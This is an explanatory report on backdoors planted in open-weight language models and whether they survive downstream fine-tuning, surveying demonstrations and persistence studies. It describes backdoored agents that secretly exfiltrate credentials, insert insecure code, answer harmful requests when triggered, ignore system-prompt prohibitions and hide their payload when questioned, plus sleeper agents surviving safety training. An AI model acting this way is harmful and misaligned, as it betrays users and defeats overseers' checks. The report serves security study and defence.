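# Backdoors inherited by fine-tunes of open-weight base models

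## What is an inherited backdoor, and who could plant one?

An inherited backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone planted in a released AI model and that carries over into models built from it. This is a concern because most organisations build their language models by taking one that somebody else has published and training it a little further on their own data. If the published model misbehaves whenever a secret pattern appears in its input, the new model may do the same, and its builders would ordinarily have no reason to look for the backdoor.

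### From base model to derivative

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and code that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training sets these numbers. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. They usually publish these on a model hub, a public site for uploading and downloading models. The best-known hub is Hugging Face, where Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories.

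A base model is a published model that others start from. Some researchers use the term only for models that haven't been trained to follow instructions, but here it also covers instruction-tuned releases, since developers start from both. Fine-tuning is further training of a base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to reproduce examples of the desired output. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, these are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A developer short of computing power may train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay the same. A derivative is any model made by fine-tuning a base model, merging it with another model, or compressing it. A checkpoint is a set of weights saved at any point in this process.

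Companies build commercial products from open-weight models. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor. Cursor started from the open-weight Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining (the bulk training on text that comes before fine-tuning), then did a short phase of SFT followed by large-scale RL.

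Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them. Developers do this to keep the base model's knowledge of language and code, but anything else in the weights can carry over too. If the new training data never involves a behaviour, fine-tuning may not change it much.

### Backdoors, and how to measure one

A backdoor is a planted behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a harmless example. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some of the training examples, Khilar put a short phrase before the question and changed the desired output to agree with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. The model learns to agree with the user when the phrase is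 present and otherwise answers as before.

Testing is unlikely to expose a backdoor by chance, because the trigger can be several tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The model that Khilar used most has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 6 × 10^18 four-token sequences.

Researchers describe a backdoor with a few numbers. Write π for the model, x for an ordinary input, x ⊕ δ for the same input with the trigger δ inserted, and a* for the payload. Following Zhan and colleagues:

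- attack success rate: ASR = the probability that π(x ⊕ δ) = a*
- false triggering rate: FTR = the probability that π(x) = a*

Persistence is how much of the attack success rate (ASR) remains after a downstream developer fine-tunes the model on clean data, meaning data that contains neither the trigger nor the payload.

Suppose a company wants a model to answer customer e-mails, and the base model it downloads has a backdoor. When an e-mail contains a certain odd phrase, the reply includes a link to a fraudulent payment page. A tester who knew the phrase could write 100 e-mails, copy each one with the phrase added, and run all 200 through the model.

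| | Triggered e-mails with the fraudulent link in the reply | Ordinary e-mails with the fraudulent link in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Base model as downloaded | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| After clean fine-tuning | 24 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The attack success rate has fallen from 96% to 24%, so a quarter of the original rate remains. The false trigger rate is 0% both times. The company tests only with ordinary e-mails, so it notices nothing before or after.

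With 100 prompts, the true rate behind the 24% could easily be anywhere between about 17% and 33%, and zero false triggers in 100 is compatible with a true FTR of up to about 3%. Even a low ASR may be worrying if an attacker can try repeatedly. Someone who sends ten such e-mails, each with an independent 24% chance, has a 94% chance that at least one works. The same success rate can also mean different things in different experiments. Zhan and colleagues count one continuation of a half-finished task as a success if it contains the attacker's command, while Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, count the share of whole tasks in which an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser) sends data to the attacker's address.

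### What the attacker controls, and until when

In security research, a threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker. The threat model for inherited backdoors is unusual because the attacker has complete control over the model at first and then almost none.

Until release, the attacker has full control of the weights and can choose the trigger and payload, train for as long as seems useful, test the result and start again. The developer then downloads a copy and alone chooses the training data, method and duration. The data are clean, and the developer does not know the trigger and usually does not suspect that there is one. Once the derivative is deployed, the attacker still needs the trigger to reach its input, because the backdoor has no effect without it.

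How hard it is to get the trigger into the model's input depends on the product. In the e-mail example, anyone can send a message. A model that processes only a firm's internal accounts is much harder to reach. Agents are easier to reach because they take in material that strangers wrote. In Zhan and colleagues' set-up, the attacker places the trigger in content that a coding agent may come across, such as a file in a software repository, and needs no account with the developer.

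Experiments differ in how much the attacker knows about the developer's plans. Zhan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the kind of task and the software around the model but has no access to the developer's training data. Boisvert and colleagues assume the attacker knows the agent's public interface (the form of its inputs and the actions it can perform) but not the later training data or schedule. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) assume the least in *UOR*, where the attacker publishes a model without knowing what task anyone will use it for. An attack that works under that assumption threatens every adopter, whereas one tuned to a single task threatens only those who use the model for that task.

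Boisvert and colleagues also study two attacks that fall outside this threat model, although they can produce a similar backdoor. In one, the attacker poses as a data supplier and sells or gives the developer poisoned training examples. In the other, the attacker plants instructions in web pages or tool outputs, so that an agent collecting training data there records malicious actions as if they were good ones. Both attacks corrupt the developer's own fine-tuning data, whereas an inherited backdoor is already in the base model's weights and needs no tampering with the fine-tuning.

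### Who could plant one

The most direct candidate is the organisation that trained the base model, or an insider there with enough access. Du and colleagues mention in passing that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor during that training. Checking that the download is authentic doesn't protect a downstream developer in this case, because the genuine model is the compromised one. Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* makes the general point that a cryptographic signature on an upload guarantees where a file came from, but not that the file is safe. There may also be no clean earlier version to compare against. The developer is left to decide whom to trust and to do whatever testing they can.

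An honest organisation can also publish a backdoored model without knowing it, if someone tampered with its training. Large models train on text gathered from the open web, where anyone can publish. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a review of security threats by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), cites the finding that about 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and that the absolute number of documents mattered more than their share of the training data. The downstream developer again holds an authentic file, but the publisher is sincerely mistaken about its safety. Once alerted, the publisher can search the training data and has good reason to release a repaired model. An attacker who only slipped documents into the data is also weaker than the one most inheritance experiments assume. They did not have the weights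 before release, so they could not check whether the backdoor had worked or train it further, and the publisher's later training, including instruction and safety training, may have weakened it.

The last candidate is a third party with no role in the original training, who downloads a good model, alters the weights and uploads the result under a plausible name. Du and colleagues describe using an account name one letter away from "facebook" and falsely claiming that the upload is the newest model for some subject or language. Such disguises can fool people, or at least draw traffic. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that copied the description of an OpenAI release almost word for word, reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. Investigators suspect that the uploaders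 inflated that figure. The harm came from a malicious script rather than the weights, so this was not a case of a backdoored model.

A downstream developer has an advantage against a re-uploader because a clean original exists. The developer can download the model from its original publisher or compare hashes (a hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes). In practice, people may do neither. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained image models. Anyone could edit the wiki page that listed its 39 models, 22 entries gave no hash, and one well-liked model's listed hash did not match its file. None of the 24 comments on that model mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues thought an innocent update was the likely cause. The hubs have since added model signing, but Zhang and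 colleagues report that few use it and that there is no standard way to verify a model's integrity across platforms.

Even people who always check hashes can't use them to tell a malicious change from a legitimate one. Much of what people download from a hub is a legitimately altered version of somebody else's model, compressed to run on a laptop or merged with another, so its hash should differ from the original's. The Hacker News lists six more repositories with a similar malicious loader, and most of them are named as altered versions of well-known models.

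### Malicious code in the files is a separate problem

Most reports of "malicious models" concern ordinary malware rather than backdoors in the sense used so far. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. Malware in the code runs on the computer that loads the model. A model with tampered weights has learned a conditional rule, and it executes nothing unusual when it loads.

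The malware problem has a known source and a fairly good remedy. For years PyTorch, a widely used programming library, saved models by default in Python's pickle format, and a pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens it. Hugging Face lists the program modules that each pickle file calls on and highlights suspicious ones, but warns that this check is not foolproof. It also scans every file for malware each time a user uploads a change, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. A more thorough remedy is a format that cannot contain code, such as safetensors, which stores a short header and then raw numbers. An external audit found no critical flaw that would let a safetensors file run arbitrary code, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026)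 describes safetensors as the default format on the hub.

None of this protects against a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights, and a safe file delivers those unchanged. As Zhang and colleagues write, safetensors "does not address malicious model behavior". A malware scanner won't detect a backdoor either, because the file contains no known malicious instructions, only weights that differ slightly from those an honest training run would have produced.

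The two threats also differ once the developer starts to fine-tune. Malware in a loading script can damage the developer's machine immediately, but it isn't stored in the weights, so a new checkpoint that holds only numbers won't contain it. A backdoor does nothing at loading time, but it is stored in the weights and is copied with them.

One recent case has features of both. Düzgün's scan of the hub found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. The main campaign hid a Windows remote-access program at the end of the model file. It later altered the chat template, the text that software wraps around every user message, so that the model printed the command to unpack the program. To a user this would look much like a payload, but the cause is readable text that a developer can inspect or replace, and the weights need not have changed. Five cases among 3.27 million repositories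 is a low count of tampered files, but it doesn't estimate how many sets of weights contain a backdoor, because the campaigns Düzgün describes used other parts of the file.

### The traffic-sign experiment of 2017

Gu and colleagues at New York University raised the worry about inherited backdoors before today's chatbots existed. They were studying image recognition, where it was already common to download a trained network and adapt it.

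The researchers began with a network that finds American traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. To its training images they added copies in which a sign carried a small sticker and the label was wrong. On signs without stickers, the resulting networks were about as accurate as one trained only on the original images (between 87.1% and 90.2% on average for three sticker designs, against 90.0%). With the sticker present, they misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed limits. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

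Next, Gu and colleagues took the role of an unsuspecting user who wants a network to sort Swedish signs into five categories. They kept the downloaded network's early layers, which pick out visual features, and retrained the final layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. For comparison, they did the same with an American network that had no backdoor.

| Starting network, after retraining on Swedish signs | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
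|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Strengthened backdoor | 68.3% | 45.1% |

When the sticker appeared, the clean network's accuracy fell 2.5 points, presumably because a sticker covers part of the sign, while the backdoored network's fell 13.3 points. The extra drop of roughly 11 points is the inherited damage. A user who tested only on ordinary signs would have preferred the backdoored network.

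In the American network, three groups of artificial neurons in the last of the feature-extracting layers responded only when the sticker was present. Retraining left that layer unchanged, so the same neurons responded to stickers on Swedish signs and passed a signal to final layers that had never received it during their clean training. Gu and colleagues therefore amplified those neurons before release. This produced a strengthened backdoor, meaning one that the attacker has modified further so that it survives clean fine-tuning. Accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest network's 70.2% on the same images, which appears to be the source of the "25%" drop in the paper's abstract. Accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to more than 4 points below the honest network, and a careful user might have rejected the model for that alone.

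The experiment showed that a backdoor can survive retraining by someone who doesn't know about it. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the user never retrained the part of the network that detected the trigger. After retraining, the backdoor reduced accuracy, but there was no sign that the attacker could still choose which wrong answer the Swedish network would give. A developer who fine-tunes a language model often updates every weight, including any that respond to the trigger, which makes the backdoor's survival much less certain. Zhan and colleagues found that clean SFT greatly weakened their backdoor but did not eliminate it.

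## Have backdoored open models actually been built or found?

Since 2023, security researchers have planted hidden behaviours in open-weight language models many times, often within a few hours and for less than $100. These demonstrations show that planting a backdoor is easy, but they are much weaker evidence about whether fine-tunes inherit backdoors. The researchers generally stopped once the backdoor worked and did not fine-tune the model on clean data, as a downstream developer would. Real cases, as opposed to demonstrations, are even less well documented.

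### Demonstrations that change what a model writes

Mithril Security produced an early example, PoisonGPT, in 2023. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin used a published editing method to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Model editing directly alters the weights that link a subject to a fact, so it needs no long training run. When a user asks who first walked on the Moon, the edited model names the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin. PoisonGPT is at best a borderline backdoor, because its trigger is a topic that any history pupil could ask about by accident.

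Huynh and Hardouin compared the edited and original models on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, and found that the models' accuracy differed by 0.1%. Changing one fact about space travel would hardly affect a toxicity score, so a good score on a general benchmark doesn't show that a model hasn't been tampered with. For the same reason, the comparison is poor evidence that the edit left the model's other knowledge intact.

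Mithril Security uploaded the model to Hugging Face under EleutherAI's name with one letter missing. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security announced what the model contained.

In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, Shankar (2025) describes BadSeek, which he made by planting something closer to a true backdoor in Alibaba's coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a numerical representation of the text to the next. Shankar altered only the first layer, so that it passes on roughly what it would have produced if the developer's instructions had included an extra line asking for malicious code. The later layers are unchanged and respond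 as if that line were there. BadSeek adds a malicious script to web pages that it writes, and a version for filtering e-mail classifies every message from a chosen domain as safe.

Shankar needed fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor to add the backdoor. He describes BadSeek as otherwise nearly identical to the original, but gives no benchmark scores. He did not test further training, but a developer who retrained only the later layers would leave the altered layer unchanged, like the user in the traffic-sign experiment who kept the early layers of a downloaded network.

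In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, reported a similar result with even less data. According to Digital Trends, she first fine-tuned a model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when the user told it not to. She then tried to plant a backdoor, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on the machine. The work took about an hour and cost under $100, and she found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones. Digital Trends does not name the model or report how well it performed on ordinary tasks. A French report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, adds that behaviours planted with this technique activate only under specific conditions.

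The figure of ten examples is not directly comparable to the roughly 250 malicious documents that were enough to backdoor models during pretraining. Those documents had to work when mixed into an enormous body of text that the attacker did not control, whereas someone who fine-tunes a finished model chooses all of the data.

flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects to Paxton-Fear's work, pointing out that an altered copy does not affect users who pin their downloads to the original release. The same post argues that open weights are easier to audit than closed ones because outside auditors can obtain them. Pinning does not help if the original release is compromised, however, and having the weights does not mean an auditor can read them. A reader's comment on Schneier's *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025) compares weights to machine code rather than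 source code.

### Demonstrations in which the model acts

In later demonstrations, the model could use tools. A coding agent consists of a language model and surrounding software, often called a harness. The model writes a request to run a command, and the harness runs the command. If a backdoored model requests a harmful command, even an uncompromised harness may run it.

ProjectDiscovery, a security company, demonstrated a backdoor in 2026 using a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B connected to OpenAI's Codex coding agent. According to the summary in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026), a trigger phrase made the agent download and run a script that collected files where developers commonly keep passwords and keys, and sent them to the attacker. ProjectDiscovery reported that the payload appeared on every prompt with the trigger and on none without it, and that the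 training cost less than $50.

Haryati and Zychlinski, who work for the software company JFrog, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to contain a backdoor that needs no trigger phrase. If the model can infer at the start of a conversation that it has a tool for running commands, it issues one command that reads a secret from its environment and sends it out through domain-name lookups, which most networked computers make. The model then answers the user normally. Training took about three hours on one Apple M2 Max. The backdoor did not activate when no command tool was available, so a tester who used the model only as a chatbot would see nothing wrong.

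The payload appeared in all 20 trials in which the system prompt prohibited this behavior, and the model never disclosed it in ten interrogations. These samples are small, so the payload's true success rate could be as low as about 86%, and the model's true disclosure rate could be as high as about 26%. The attack works only if the harness runs the first command without human approval, a secret is accessible, and the lookups reach the public internet, so a server that answers only approved lookups stops it.

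Ordinary agent training may be more likely to disturb a backdoor with a situational trigger, meant to activate in every agent, than one triggered by an arbitrary secret phrase. The experiment was not designed to measure this. If a developer fine-tunes the model to be a better agent, the training conversations will probably show a command tool at the start, followed by an ordinary first action. This would train the model to respond correctly to triggered inputs, which could weaken the backdoor directly. A secret phrase would almost never occur in the developer's data.

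In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the company Mada planted the same behaviour in five models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The models repaired security flaws in code correctly, but added a harmless marker line whenever the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The line appeared in all 613 kernel tests and none of the 328 others. Of the kernel tests, 463 involved files that Mada had kept out of training, so the models had learned to recognise kernel code in general. But all the tests used the same kind of repair task, so the perfect score might not carry over to a different product. Mada puts the computing cost at about $30.

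Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a cruder backdoor in the very small model Qwen3-0.6B. When given a trigger phrase, the model collects credentials and the session record to send to an outside address. Chaos Labs writes that the model otherwise behaves "(relatively) normally", and supports this with a few example answers but no measurement.

### BadEngram and the memory table

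BadEngram, from September 2026, targets a large table of learned values, a component that has only recently appeared in large open models. The model uses short sequences of words in the input to choose which rows to look up, and a gate (a number between 0 and 1, computed from the context) controls how strongly the retrieved values affect the rest of the computation. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, has a table of about 51 billion parameters.

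In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the weights that process values retrieved from the table, about 0.019% of the model's parameters. The backdoor was meant to make the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They built a separate backdoored version for each of two standard collections of such requests, worded all the requests to get around refusals, and counted how often the model gave a genuinely harmful answer.

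| | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, trigger present | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, trigger present | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The second row shows that the trigger has almost no effect on an unaltered model, so the rise in the last row comes from the altered weights. The version prepared on AdvBench also worked on HarmBench requests, giving harmful answers to 45.0% of them with the trigger and 2.5% without it. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the backdoored model scored 84% and the original 87%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

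To find out how the backdoor worked, Fogel and colleagues built a miniature model of 14.2 million parameters in which they could change one step at a time. The attack succeeded 96.6% of the time. When they kept the trigger in the input but replaced the retrieved values with those from a clean model, the rate fell to 0.15%, and when they instead closed the gates over the trigger, it fell to 0.32%. When they copied the altered memory outputs into an otherwise clean model, the rate was again 96.6%. In the miniature model, the backdoor therefore ran entirely through the memory component, and comparing only the main weights with the original would show no difference. Fogel and colleagues did not repeat these tests on the large model, so the mechanism there is less certain.

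The method worked less well on an older DeepSeek model that had no memory component. After Fogel and colleagues added one, the backdoored version gave harmful answers to 79.5% of triggered requests, but also to 23.9% of requests without the trigger. Ordinary safety tests would probably detect a false trigger rate that high.

Fogel and colleagues call the backdoor persistent because it is stored in the model's weights, but their main text includes no test of whether it survives clean fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tunes only the main weights would leave the altered memory weights intact, but might still change how the rest of the model responds to them.

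### What the demonstrations measured

| Demonstration | Model | Payload | Reported cost | Behaviour without the trigger | Clean fine-tuning afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | GPT-J-6B | One false historical fact | None given | 0.1% difference on a toxicity benchmark | None reported |
| BadSeek, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Malicious script in web pages | 30 minutes on one graphics processor | "Nearly identical", no scores | None reported |
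| Paxton-Fear, July 2026 | Not named in the press account | Code open to remote attack | Under $100, about an hour | No figure in the press account | None mentioned in the press account |
| ProjectDiscovery, 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B | Theft of stored credentials | Under $50 | No false triggers on clean prompts | None mentioned in Haryati and Zychlinski's summary |
| BadEngram, September 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Answers to harmful requests | No price in the main text | 84% against 87% on factual questions | None in the main text |
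| Model-as-a-Trojan, October 2026 | Qwen3-8B | Theft of a secret from the agent's environment | About three hours on one Apple M2 Max | Silent with no command tool | None among the contributions the authors list |
| Mada | Five models, from 8 to 120 billion parameters | Harmless marker line in kernel code | About $30 | No marker in 328 other tests, repairs still correct | None reported |
| Chaos Labs | Qwen3-0.6B | Theft of credentials and session record | One day's work | "(Relatively)" normal, no scores | None reported |

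The last column matters most for inheritance. Every attack success rate in these demonstrations was measured on the model as the attacker would release it. A company that deploys the model unchanged would face roughly that rate, but one that fine-tunes it first might face a much lower rate, as in Zhan and colleagues' experiment.

Mithril Security used PoisonGPT to announce a product that certifies where models come from, and Mada's employer sells a security platform, so both companies have a commercial reason to publish attacks that worked and leave out those that didn't. Their figures are therefore weaker evidence of how reliably an average attacker would succeed. This has little effect on the basic finding that backdoors can work, since several separate groups have built them in models from several publishers. Microsoft researchers have joined these groups with *Trained to betray* (Minnich,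 Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

### What has turned up outside demonstrations

Security companies find malicious models on public hubs, but they usually count models with malicious code in their files. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found such code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Like Düzgün's five, these 400 don't show how common planted behaviour is.

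None of the works discussed here names a confirmed planted backdoor in a widely used open-weight base model. Mada writes that the attack has "already happened in the wild", but his example is PoisonGPT, which a security company made and then announced. Shankar wrote in 2025 that nobody knew whether models such as DeepSeek-R1 contained a backdoor. A reader replied that open models "definitely" do, but cited Anthropic research in which the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. People who write about this threat would have good reason to mention a real case if they knew of one, so the lack of an example is some evidence that none has been found. They did not search systematically, though, and could have missed one.

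The closest thing to a candidate for a backdoored open model is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In November 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese government treats as politically sensitive. The share of answers with vulnerabilities rose from 19% with no such mention to 27.2% when the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused to write software for the banned religious movement Falun Gong in 45% of attempts.

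This looks a little like a backdoor, with a place name as the trigger and insecure code as the payload. But the attack success rate would be 27.2% and the false triggering rate 19%, whereas the deliberate backdoors above mostly have a false triggering rate close to zero. CrowdStrike's researchers thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. They suggested that the behaviour might be an unintended side effect of training it to follow Chinese political rules, and compared this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more broadly.

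That explanation is plausible, but no one outside DeepSeek can easily confirm it. An attacker who wanted deniability might also prefer a modest rise in ordinary mistakes to a payload that appears every time. CrowdStrike's finding is relevant to inheritance even if nobody planted the weakness, because a side effect of training is stored in the weights just as a backdoor is. For a developer building on DeepSeek-R1, whether the weakness carries over matters more than where it came from.

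In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also published an evaluation of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

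These weaknesses are serious, and some may well pass to derivatives. But anyone can exploit them with plainly worded instructions, while a backdoor responds to a pattern that its planter chose. Less safety training could produce the same weaknesses. CAISI's figures are evidence that the models resist attacks poorly, but they are almost no help in judging whether the models contain a secret trigger.

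### How much the lack of a confirmed case is worth

Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that a particular base model contains a planted backdoor. Let d be the probability that such a backdoor would have been publicly confirmed by now. If there is no confirmed report, the probability that the model contains a backdoor becomes p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1%. If investigators would catch 90% of backdoors, the lack of a report reduces the probability to about 0.1%, which is reassuring. If they would catch only 5%, the probability falls just to 0.95%. The value of a clean record therefore depends almost entirely on d, the chance that investigators would catch a backdoor, and there are good reasons to think d is low.

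To confirm a backdoor, someone has to trigger the payload, notice it, and show that it was deliberate. Ordinary use rarely triggers it, and targeted testing is not much better. Microsoft observes that testing for known behaviours is fairly straightforward, while assurance against unknown manipulation is harder. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a scanner for poisoned models but call detecting them a longstanding problem.

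If the payload does appear, it may look like a mistake. Models often write insecure code and get facts wrong, and Shankar notes that it would be difficult to distinguish a planted flaw from an accidental one. Researchers measured a suspicious pattern in DeepSeek-R1, for example, but could not determine where it came from. The best evidence of intent would be in the training data and internal records, but the publisher usually holds these and may be the suspect. An attacker who has compromised a popular model may also save the backdoor for one valuable target, and a victim who works out what happened may prefer not to publicise it.

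None of this is a reason to suspect any particular model. The lack of reports either lowers the probability that a given model is backdoored or leaves it about the same. The demonstrations raise that probability slightly because they show that planting a backdoor is feasible, but they don't show how many people have tried. Fogel and colleagues say the same of their own work, which they designed to establish that such an attack exists, not how common it is.

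Attackers also have easier options, such as putting malicious code in model files, which criminals already do and which needs no trigger. A well-known publisher who planted a backdoor would risk its reputation. Someone who re-uploads an altered model has less to lose, but has to persuade people to use the copy instead of the original. In both cases the backdoor also has to survive the downstream developer's fine-tuning.

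## Does ordinary fine-tuning erase a planted backdoor?

Clean fine-tuning usually weakens a planted backdoor. In some studies almost nothing of the backdoor remains after a few hundred training steps, while in others it works as well as before after training on thousands of clean examples. In the experiments below, the attackers did not train the backdoor to resist later fine-tuning before releasing the model.

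### Two early results that seem to conflict

Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, found that fine-tuning removes a backdoor quickly. They used models trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Users give such a model a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. They planted a backdoor in text classification, such as judging whether a film review is positive, so that the model gave the attacker's chosen label when one randomly chosen token appeared in the text.

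They then trained the backdoored model further on ordinary text. A training step, or update, is one small adjustment of the weights, computed from a batch of examples. About 500 steps were enough to remove the backdoor, compared with about 400,000 steps to pretrain these models in the first place. The results for GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, depended on the text:

| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
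|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6% | 83% |
| Backdoored model | 97% | 93% |
| After training on web text | 13% | 86% |
| After training on e-books | 6% | 87% |
| After training on Wikipedia articles | 37% | 73% |

The original model chooses the attacker's label 6% of the time by mistake, so even complete removal of the backdoor could not bring the rate below 6%. Fine-tuning on e-books reached that rate, and fine-tuning on web text came close. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, about a third of the backdoor's effect remained. Some of that may be ordinary error, since the model had also become ten points less accurate than the original. Kandpal and colleagues call fine-tuning an effective defence on all three kinds of text, which seems to overstate the Wikipedia result.

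They also found that the number of steps needed to remove the backdoor did not depend on how long the attacker had spent planting it, so an attacker using this method could not make the backdoor last just by training it for longer.

The following year, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) reported nearly the opposite in *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned backdoors into language models, and the backdoors survived later safety training. In one test, described by Zhan and colleagues, the backdoor made the model write code with a security flaw. The safety training was reinforcement learning that used a second model, trained on people's preferences, to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. The backdoors stayed active throughout. In one configuration, the model inserted flaws slightly more often after the training than before it. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or could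 reflect a model that had become more capable.

### Why safety training is a different test

These two results are compatible because the experiments differ in almost every respect. Kandpal and colleagues gave a small text-continuation model a backdoor that produced a single wrong label, then trained the model to predict every word of a large body of clean new text. The *Sleeper Agents* payload was working code, and the reinforcement learning rewarded the model for good answers it had written itself.

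The difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning probably matters a great deal. Supervised fine-tuning can force large changes to the weights, because the examples may contain text the model was unlikely to produce. Reinforcement learning only pushes the model towards the better of its own answers. If the trigger never appears during training, the model never produces the payload, so the scoring never penalises it. If the model already answers ordinary requests well, there is also little else to correct.

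The purpose of the training also differs. A model's maker uses safety training to change the model's general behavior before release, so *Sleeper Agents* tests whether a maker can remove a backdoor it does not know about. A downstream developer does not know the model's history and has a narrower aim, such as sorting invoices or answering customers in a particular style. Fine-tuning for that task may overwrite the backdoor by accident, even though safety training did not remove it, or may leave it intact because the task has so little to do with it.

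An attacker who re-uploads an altered copy also has an advantage, because the maker's safety training is already over and the backdoor has to survive only what the next developer does to the model.

### A test on coding agents

In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues ran a test much closer to the downstream developer's situation. They backdoored three of Alibaba's open coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B) and Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion (30B). They then turned each one into an agent that repairs software, as such a developer would.

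The trigger was a comment in code that the agent would read during its work. The payload was a command that uploads a file of secrets to the attacker's address. The researchers planted the backdoor using pairs of examples whose inputs were identical except for the trigger. The example with the trigger ended with the malicious command, and the other ended with the agent's normal next action.

The training and test data came from 9,094 records of an agent working through software tasks. Zhan and colleagues split the records by task, so that the attacker and the developer trained on different tasks and the final tests used tasks neither had seen. This makes the test harder for the attacker, who in practice might have used some of the same public data as the developer.

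In the first stage, the developer fine-tuned the model on 5,000 records of successful repairs for 3,000 updates, or nearly five passes through the data. The second stage was 150 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,600 further tasks. The agent attempted each task four times, and training made the better attempts more likely. An attempt earned full marks if it fixed the problem, part marks if the proposed change resembled the correct one, and nothing if the agent proposed no change.

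To measure the attack success rate (ASR), the researchers inserted the trigger into 100 half-finished tasks and looked at the agent's next response. In the main test they inserted it at a random point in the conversation, and in a second test at the earliest possible point, when the agent had done little or no work.

| Model | As released, random point | After SFT, random point | After RL, random point | After SFT, earliest point | After RL, earliest point |
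|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's weakening. The developer in this experiment was not trying to remove a backdoor but still reduced the attack success rate by 80% to 93%. In the main test, the backdoor still worked some of the time in all three models. The attack success rate also rose and fell during fine-tuning, so stopping a little earlier or later might have given a somewhat different result.

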